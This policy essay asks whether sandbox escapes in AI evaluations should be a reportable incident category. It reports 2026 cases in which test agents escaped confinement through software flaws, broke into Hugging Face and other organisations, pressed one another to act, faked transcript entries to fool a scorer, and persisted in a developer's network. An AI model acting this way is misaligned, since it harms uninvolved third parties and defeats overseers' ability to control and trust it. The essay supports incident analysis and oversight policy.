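# Should sandbox escapes in AI evaluations be a separate category of reportable cyber incident?

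## Sandboxes, evaluations and incident reports

In AI testing, a sandbox escape occurs when an AI agent reaches computer systems outside the environment meant to confine it. The term comes from computer security, where it has a somewhat different meaning. Sandbox escapes became a public policy issue in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later described the incident in a technical report.

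Many laws require organisations to report cyber incidents, which are broadly events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, though the wording varies by law. Most of these rules assume either an attacker or harm that has already occurred. An agent that strays outside its own developer's test fits neither description well, and after several such events in 2026 it was unclear whether anyone had to report them, to whom, and in what detail. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies decide how, when and what to report, and that governments are demanding change. One possible change is to make sandbox escapes a separate reportable category.

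### Agents, and why developers test them for hacking

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out many steps towards a goal on its own. A chatbot answers a question with text. An agent built on the same model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours if the task is long. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and two US security agencies, describes the usual construction as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools and may coordinate several sub-agents. (The guidance speaks of "SI agents". SI, for super intelligence, has been the US administration's official word for AI since an executive order of 2026, and it implies nothing about how capable a system is.)

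An evaluation tests what a model can or will do, and developers often run one before release. They test hacking, among other skills, because malicious users could do a great deal of damage with a model that is good at it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists offensive cyberattacks among the "capabilities of concern" that could harm society on a large scale, along with model autonomy and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

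Models sold to the public usually have safeguards against such use. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. For a cyber evaluation, a developer may weaken both. OpenAI said that the models in its July test had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". The software developer Simon Willison quoted the company's reason on his blog: it runs the test without its production classifiers to "estimate maximal cyber capabilities". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also disabled some of the providers' safeguards to find out the most the agents could do, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

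There is a sound reason to turn down a model's safeguards when testing its hacking skills. If the model refuses to attempt a break-in, the test measures its refusals and shows little about what it could do for someone who had found a way around them. But this means that the agents with the strongest hacking skills run with the fewest restraints on using them, often before anyone outside the company has heard of the model. Safety during the test then depends much more on the sandbox.

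### What a sandbox should prevent

The problem of confining a program predates the term "sandbox". Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on his own data and wants to be certain that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The surest rule would forbid the confined program to call any other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical because the rule would have to cover even innocent-looking requests to the operating system, which can carry information out. He proposed finding and blocking every possible channel instead, but admitted that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

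*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) used "sandboxing", a term it credited to an earlier paper, to mean confining a program to a restricted environment in which it can act freely. The paper's system, Janus, confined the programs that early web browsers opened to display downloaded documents. When such a program tried to do something sensitive, such as open a file or connect to another machine, Janus intercepted the request to the operating system and allowed it only if some part of its policy explicitly permitted it. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* still includes a similar definition, under which a sandbox is a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resource it isn't authorised to use.

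An evaluation sandbox applies the same idea to an agent. It should block the agent's access to the developer's internal systems and the public internet, or allow only the connections the task requires. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using a strict list of permitted destinations where possible and routing any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They also tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

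Security specialists already use the phrase "sandbox escape", usually to mean a flaw or an attacker's technique. The *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program FAQ*, from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, applies it to a bug that lets malicious code run outside the browser's sandbox or get round its protections. Someone who finds such a bug reports it as a vulnerability, whether or not anybody has exploited it. MITRE's *Escape to Host*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes "adversaries" who break out of a container, a common form of software isolation, to reach the machine underneath. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps MITRE's technique to "Virtual machine escape", a label for recording such an event after it has happened. The recording scheme files that label under hacking, as a way of exploiting a vulnerability.

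These entries only partly fit an escaping agent, because they presuppose an outsider who wants to get in. Goldberg and colleagues feared an outsider who would send a malicious document to gain control of the program that opened it. In an evaluation, the developer supplies the program, the task and the sandbox, and the agent may leave simply because that seems to be the way to finish its task. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a NIST workshop in May, distinguishes incidents in which AI is the object of an adversary's attack from those in which AI is the subject and its misuse or malfunction causes harm. An escaping agent is a subject, but the working definition for that group requires harm, so an agent that got out and damaged nothing would seem to fit neither group. Five months later, NIST and its partner agencies called uninstructed actions of this sort "control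 incidents", with no requirement of harm.

Janus protected the user who chose to run it, whereas an evaluation sandbox also protects third parties, who may not know that a test is under way.

The agent may also have met no barrier at all. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found open network access in 19 of the 22 incidents it recorded. These were not necessarily all mistakes, since an operator may open the network on purpose, as the UK institute did in its tests. But the figure suggests that "escape" describes many of these events badly. When an agent defeats a working barrier, other developers learn something about its skill, and perhaps about a flaw in software they also use. If the barrier was missing by mistake, the lesson is mostly about the operator, although the agent still went somewhere its task gave it no reason to go. The older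 label, which refers to exploiting a vulnerability, fits a defeated barrier much better than a missing one.

### What incident reports are for

The most urgent use of a report is to warn people. An organisation that is unaware an agent has been in its systems will not know to change its passwords or check what it has lost. NIST, NSA and CISA name three audiences for reports in their guidance (affected parties, government and the public), with a separate practice for each. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued that the guidance still leaves victims "dangerously exposed". An authority that hears of an intrusion early can also alert other possible targets while the agent, or whatever it left behind, is still active.

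Learning from incidents takes longer and needs more detail. Two years before the Hugging Face intrusion, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that developers and governments can learn from information about failures how and where safeguards break down, and that this information could help developers draw up emergency plans. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, judged existing reporting processes insufficient for understanding incidents with agents. They wrote that an investigator may need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They recommended that developers keep such material and hand it over on request. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argued more generally that AI harms are easier to deal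 with when everyone works from the same factual record.

Reports also serve enforcement, because a regulator cannot check whether a company followed the law, or its own published safety rules, during an event the regulator doesn't know about. This purpose conflicts with learning, since a company that expects a penalty has a reason to write less. The Frontier Model Forum emphasizes that conflict in its brief of 12 May 2026, saying that the value of shared information "erodes quickly" once participants fear legal or regulatory consequences. It also separates three activities that people often treat as one.

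| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | At once, when someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who takes part | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

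In this scheme, reports go to an authority, and affected parties come under response. A law could therefore require a developer to inform a regulator within days but leave the owner of the entered system to discover the incident alone, unless it also required that the owner be warned or the regulator passed the news on.

The Forum wants reporting to be mandatory only under narrowly defined conditions. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that serious ones get overlooked, and that vague definitions lead companies to interpret their duties differently, which makes the results impossible to compare. It would keep sharing voluntary for most near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. It adds that deadlines should not assume the investigation is finished, and that a duty to report does not by itself give the recipient the capacity to act.

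The Frontier Model Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, which is a reason to read its brief with some caution. The brief's point about noise is fair, but its voluntary alternative is weaker. Under a March 2025 agreement, members share information about flaws in models, threats against models, and capabilities of concern. An escape could be shared as evidence of a worrying capability, but none of these categories describes the event itself. The Forum has so far piloted the sharing among its own members, so a non-member company would not learn through it that an agent had been on the company's servers. The Forum also does not offer itself as a substitute for a regulator. Its slides for the same NIST workshop in May state that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

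### Three questions and a test

Treating sandbox escapes as a separate category could mean giving them their own definition, their own duty to report, or their own recipient and form for reports. Any of these can exist without the others. Federal guidance defines a control incident, for example, but imposes no duty to report one because the guidance is voluntary. A general law on cyber incidents may impose a duty without a special definition, if it covers any intrusion (access to a system without its owner's permission) regardless of who or what carried it out. A developer may also have a duty to report to an office whose form assumes an attacker and has no space for the agent's instructions, the safeguards that were off, or the state of the barrier. In that case, adding a few questions to the form might achieve more than passing a new statute.

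The same test applies to all three. A category is worth having if it makes someone report an event, or a fact about it, that would not otherwise come out through existing laws, voluntary disclosure or a victim's own investigation. A category that only renames events companies already report in full does not pass. The Forum's concern about noise is relevant to how broadly to define a category that passes.

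Some evidence suggests that many incidents do not become public. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, observed that the public knew of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. This does not show that the incidents went unreported, because a confidential report to a regulator would leave no public trace. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) gave more direct evidence, noting that after the Hugging Face case, developers identified similar incidents that nobody had "previously discovered or disclosed".

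Those two possibilities call for different remedies. A duty to report can reveal an event that a company knows about and has kept to itself. It doesn't help with an event the company never noticed, unless having the category gives the company a reason to look for such events. Lampson warned in 1973 that a program that leaks data will generally leave its victim with no sign that anything has happened.

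Missing facts about known incidents also count. In 9 of the 22 incidents in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization*, the record does not show whether the agent could have completed its task within the limits it had. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the agent ignored a permitted route or its operator had set it an impossible task. A category that only required developers to answer this question would pass the test, even for events that were already public.

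## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face probably had no permitted way to finish their tasks. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in software and prove it by retrieving a string called a flag. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that the benchmark's developers think 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

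Both reports came out on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the intrusion and three months after some of its staff first saw agents in training access the internet against the rules.

### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs appeared during training on 8 May, when an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried and failed to reach them through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another in the same service, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. By 26 May, some agents had defeated a working barrier and reached the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

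On 13 May an agent also intruded on a Hugging Face user's account without escaping its sandbox. It had permitted web access, found the user's login token already exposed online, and used it without permission to look for a missing file. On 26 May other agents used six exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, and an agent then ran a small application there. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the July intrusion. Hugging Face did not mention the May events when it disclosed the July breach, and it may not have known about them.

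In June the problem spread to an ExploitGym evaluation. Agents gained administrator control of the package service on 26 June, and the next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gave no reason for this advice in its report.

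The agents' heavy traffic continued and brought the service down late on 4 July. This time responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt version. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But one team at the company had seen such a board in May, and the 27 June responders had also recognised one. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also said that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

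By 5 July, OpenAI had evidence that agents under test had taken over one of its own systems. A rule that requires a report only after an outside company is compromised would not have applied yet. A report at that point would have described a near miss, six days before the agents reached Hugging Face's production servers. Nobody can say whether an outside authority would have acted on it, but writing it might have led someone at OpenAI to connect the May sighting, the June alert and the outage.

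### When the attack began, and how large it was

The agents got out of the sandbox in July by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software that supplied their packages. The evaluation environment had no direct internet access, and OpenAI's network controls were working, since on 9 July they blocked one agent's attempt to connect before it found a way round them. The escape therefore took considerable skill. OpenAI's choices mattered too, since it knew that agents had compromised the same package service a few days earlier.

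Published accounts give different start dates for the attack because they count from different events. Fortune (2026) put the start on 9 July, which matches the first action in Hugging Face's forensic record, at 02:28 UTC that day, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed that record from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, so it includes preparations made outside its own infrastructure. OpenAI and METR used 11 July, when agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers and, some hours later, ran their own commands on them. Hugging Face's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure also fits a start on 11 July, because the last recorded action was on the afternoon of 13 July.

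The start of the incident could also be dated to 8 July, when the agents reached the open internet, or to 10 July, when one of them found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users, checked them and shared them with the others. If a reporting form includes a start date, it should specify whether that is the date of the escape, the first use of somebody else's account or the first compromise of the victim's own systems.

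The widely quoted total of about 17,600 actions covers 9 to 13 July. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, more than a quarter of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had compromised any production server. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions. Fortune reported that most of the actions failed, so the total is a better measure of the agents' persistence than of the damage they caused.

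METR counted the agents involved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, each in its own run. About 1,200 reached the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This was a single intrusion for Hugging Face but hundreds of test runs with different assigned tasks for OpenAI, so a rule that counts incidents by agent or by run would give a very different number from one that counts victims.

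### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging platform.

Some of the private data the agents accessed belonged to Hugging Face's users. The agents read rows from private datasets and took private archives, including a 731 MB file from one user's account that contained material for CyberGym, a related benchmark. They put some of what they took into public repositories on Hugging Face, in at least one case after encrypting it. They also made changes in a private source code repository and proposed them for inclusion in the company's software, but the changes were never released.

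Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on the company's site. The company had also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. It was still working out whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data, and promised to contact any affected parties directly.

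In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI's August report gives more detail on two outside services. At Modal, a cloud computing company, an agent took control of a customer's application and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. At the other service, identified only as "Organization 1", the agents stored files in a user's account.

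These cases make it harder to say who the victim is, because the agents entered customers' accounts and applications without breaching the platforms that hosted them. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of the services. A duty to warn only the service might leave the account holder uninformed.

### How the two companies connected their incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model the system used or who ran it. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had broken or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), but both suggestions were wrong. Hugging Face had already reported the incident to law enforcement agencies by 16 July, four days before it learned whose agents were responsible.

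The press had no better information. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the breach to "an AI agent framework" and called it one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack. It identified the means of attack but named nobody who could stop or explain it. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines.

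OpenAI initially thought it might be among those harmed. As a customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it did so on 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July.

On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual use of credentials in its research systems. At first nobody there linked it to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that evening, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. A week after the last recorded action against Hugging Face, the two companies compared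 their findings and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

This is a problem for designing a reporting system because each company could have filed an honest report without naming the other. Hugging Face would have described an intrusion by an unknown attacker, and OpenAI would have described a test that had gone wrong. An office that received both reports might have matched them sooner if they contained comparable technical details, while two separate offices might never have matched them.

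### The compromise of OpenAI's own network

The alert of 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which was separate from the chain of events at Hugging Face. From 9 July, agents tried to get altered software into the systems that ran their tests, although OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. They gained new administrator access to the package service on 13 July. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets, such as access credentials, from a cloud store. They may also have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

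Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model. They found material earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access, so stopping the original runs would not have removed the danger. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the workloads involving the main model's family by 23 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI said that none of this affected its customers' data or its products. But it was a serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and would have been even if the agents had never touched Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore both operated the attacking agents and was one of their targets. A report that covered only the outside victim would have left out the activity that led to the discovery. Without that activity, OpenAI might have kept blaming someone else for the Hugging Face breach, at least until Hugging Face followed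 up the server name.

### Who told the agents to attack, and why they did it

No human ordered the attack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post that accompanied the technical report, refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but only in a narrow way. METR found that the instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw in its target and warned that any other approach would fail.

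The agents gave one another instructions. One coordinated much of the work on the message board and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments there. OpenAI's post describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused after noting in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces as it works, that its task didn't cover an outside service. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It is therefore accurate but incomplete to say that no human directed the activity, and an investigator would want the messages between agents as well as the operator's prompt.

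Early explanations of the motive were also incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's similar conclusion that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the solutions. METR, which had the agents' transcripts, concluded instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. According to METR, the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

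The agents were cheating on either account, and the difference hardly mattered to Hugging Face, but it does affect what an early report can be expected to contain. Both companies gave an explanation within about two weeks of the attack, based on evidence that didn't settle the question. METR's findings count heavily against Fortune's suggestion on 29 July that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. In their reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined in, mostly to help the shared research into cheating.

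METR also found evidence that agents had tampered with the transcripts. About 7% of those it examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the cases METR found were small tests, apparently meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than human investigators. But transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

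### What METR could not examine

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, which they estimated covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They could not query the internal research model behind most of the attack. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents because there was so much material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR warned that they had made errors and that it could not rule out deliberate deception by them.

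OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. This left out the events in May and the compromise of OpenAI's network between 13 and 19 July. The agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or concealed anything. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

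OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that, while drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. METR stands by its findings, and nothing in the report suggests that they are wrong. But an investigator that needs a company's invitation has to consider how its report will affect future invitations, whereas an authority with a legal right of access would not.

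### What OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI announced on its blog that it was responsible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" in a social media post (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Neither the July blog post nor the August report mentions notifying any public authority. OpenAI may still have notified one, and whether any law required it to is a separate question.

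The blog post of 21 July was informative for an account written a day after the discovery. It said that the agents had used a previously unknown flaw to get past the network restrictions and had then moved through OpenAI's research environment. It did not mention the sightings in May, the alert of 27 June or the outage. It also called the more capable model "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. That correction could matter under rules that apply only to models on the market.

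Further details came in stages and partly under pressure. On 24 July, Fortune reported that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that outsiders were still waiting to learn how the agents had escaped, although Hugging Face had by then published a detailed timeline of its side. OpenAI added some facts to its blog post on 28 and 29 July and gave others in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

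| Fact | How it became public | Who else could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face found this out itself |
| The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI, 21 July | Perhaps Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server |
| Agents had entered four accounts on other services | OpenAI, 28 July | The services or account holders, if they noticed |
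| Agents had used message boards in training since May and stayed active in OpenAI's network after 13 July | OpenAI's Black Hat talk | Only OpenAI or its staff |
| Staff had let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June | OpenAI's report, 26 August | Only OpenAI or its staff |
| About 700 agents had joined the attack | METR, 26 August | Nobody without OpenAI's transcripts |

Even without OpenAI's disclosures, Hugging Face's investigation would have made the intrusion public and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. But almost everything the public knows about the causes and the missed warnings depended on OpenAI's willingness to publish. The company deserves credit for releasing facts that embarrassed it and for letting outsiders read its agents' transcripts. However, it decided what to release and when, and set the limits of the only outside investigation with published findings.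 The decision to let the evaluation continue after 27 June may have missed the best chance to prevent the intrusion, and the only public account of that decision is one sentence in OpenAI's report.

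## Tests connected to the live internet: Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had done anything similar. From 23 July it searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, grouped the six runs into three incidents.

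These agents were working in test environments built by Irregular, an Israeli company that assesses models for several developers before release. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online by mistake, so none of the agents had to get past a barrier to reach the internet.

### Anthropic's six runs

Each incident began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden string. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products. The models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

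The most serious damage occurred because Irregular had given a fictional company a name that happened to match the domain of a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. The model extracted credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

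Claude Mythos 5 also harmed organisations that had no connection with the exercise, not even a shared name. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for the fictional company's systems to install. It went to great lengths to open an account there, including trying to obtain money for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including a security company's malware scanner. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

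In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, identified the target as real, and stopped.

Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not detected the intrusions, and nobody outside Anthropic appears to have asked about them. Without Anthropic's search and decision to publish, the incidents would probably have remained unknown. Anthropic already had the transcripts but had not checked them for this problem until another company's incident prompted it to.

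The search relied on AI agents to find suspicious runs, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its own target and tried eight times to exit the task. When it couldn't, it looked for other ways to finish and attacked a third party's machine, where it gained administrator access and viewed one person's personal information.

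Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further case of similar severity. It had reported honestly in July, but had undercounted the incidents and dated the earliest to April instead of January. Any deadline short enough to help victims will produce reports that need this kind of correction.

### The same evaluator's tests at OpenAI, Meta and Google

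Irregular had run the scenario with the shared domain name for several customers. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website with the same domain name as the fictional target. OpenAI (2026) published the case on 4 August. The model had exploited a basic vulnerability, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data, although its audit was still under way.

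Meta's case became public through the press the next day. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported for The Information that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta was less specific in its statement, quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Meta declined to tell NPR (2026) more about what the model had done. The most serious claim, that the model changed the company's systems, therefore comes from an anonymous source.

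On 7 August, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, requesting answers by 7 September. She asked, among other things, whether the company had notified any federal agency, when it had detected the activity, and when it had told the affected organisation. A reporting form would collect the same facts without a legislator having to request them.

Google was the slowest to disclose. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said it had contacted the affected companies. According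 to a spokesperson cited in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google had also notified authorities, but the article doesn't say which ones.

Google gave two reasons for not telling the public. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports the first, that the models had done no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports the second, that Google's safety checks had worked as intended, since Gemini stopped each time. But guessing the password to someone else's system is an intrusion even if it causes no damage. Both reasons also depend on thresholds Google set for itself and on its own account of what the model did.

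| Models under test | Internet access | When the agents acted | When the public learned | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's (first three incidents) | Open by mistake | From April | 30 July | The developer's own search |
| Anthropic's (fourth incident) | Open by mistake | January | 9 September | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| OpenAI's (domain-name case) | Open by mistake | Before 29 July | 4 August | Notice from Irregular |
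| Meta's | Open by mistake | Before August | 5 August | A press report |
| Google's | Open by mistake | May | 18 September | A press report |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's (UK government tests) | Open on purpose | 25–28 July | 4 August | The institute's own monitoring |

### What an outside evaluator knows

By the end of July, Irregular knew more about these incidents as a group than any of its customers did. It published its account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* (2026). Irregular wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". But Google's involvement did not become public for another five weeks, so readers in August had good reason to think that every affected developer had already come forward.

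This is a weakness in any rule that applies only to developers. An evaluator may be the first to learn of an incident, or the only one to see that several developers have the same problem, and its customers may prefer that it keep quiet. Extending the duty to evaluators would close the gap, but it would also produce several reports about one fault. Irregular says that the later disclosures all concern the issue Anthropic had already made public and are "not materially separate incidents". Counting them as one incident is reasonable if the aim is to repair the test, but less so for the three companies that Gemini entered. It also doesn't fit all of Anthropic's cases, since the first three each arose in a different fictional scenario.

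The companies did not fully agree about the cause either. Anthropic called it both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its partner. A source told Axios, in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, but the companies had not settled the exact procedures and safeguards. Irregular says the access was unintentional in these cases, although it defends controlled access because real attackers use the internet. The barrier may have been missing because each side had a different idea of what the other had set up. An investigator would need both the network settings and the agreement between developer and evaluator to find out.

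Such events are also hard to spot in a hacking test. Irregular said they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security monitors aren't much help, because they also flag the attacks the model is supposed to carry out. The problem may not affect every evaluator. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

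### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools while solving a challenge on a cyber range, a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are rough because the runs influenced one another. One Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

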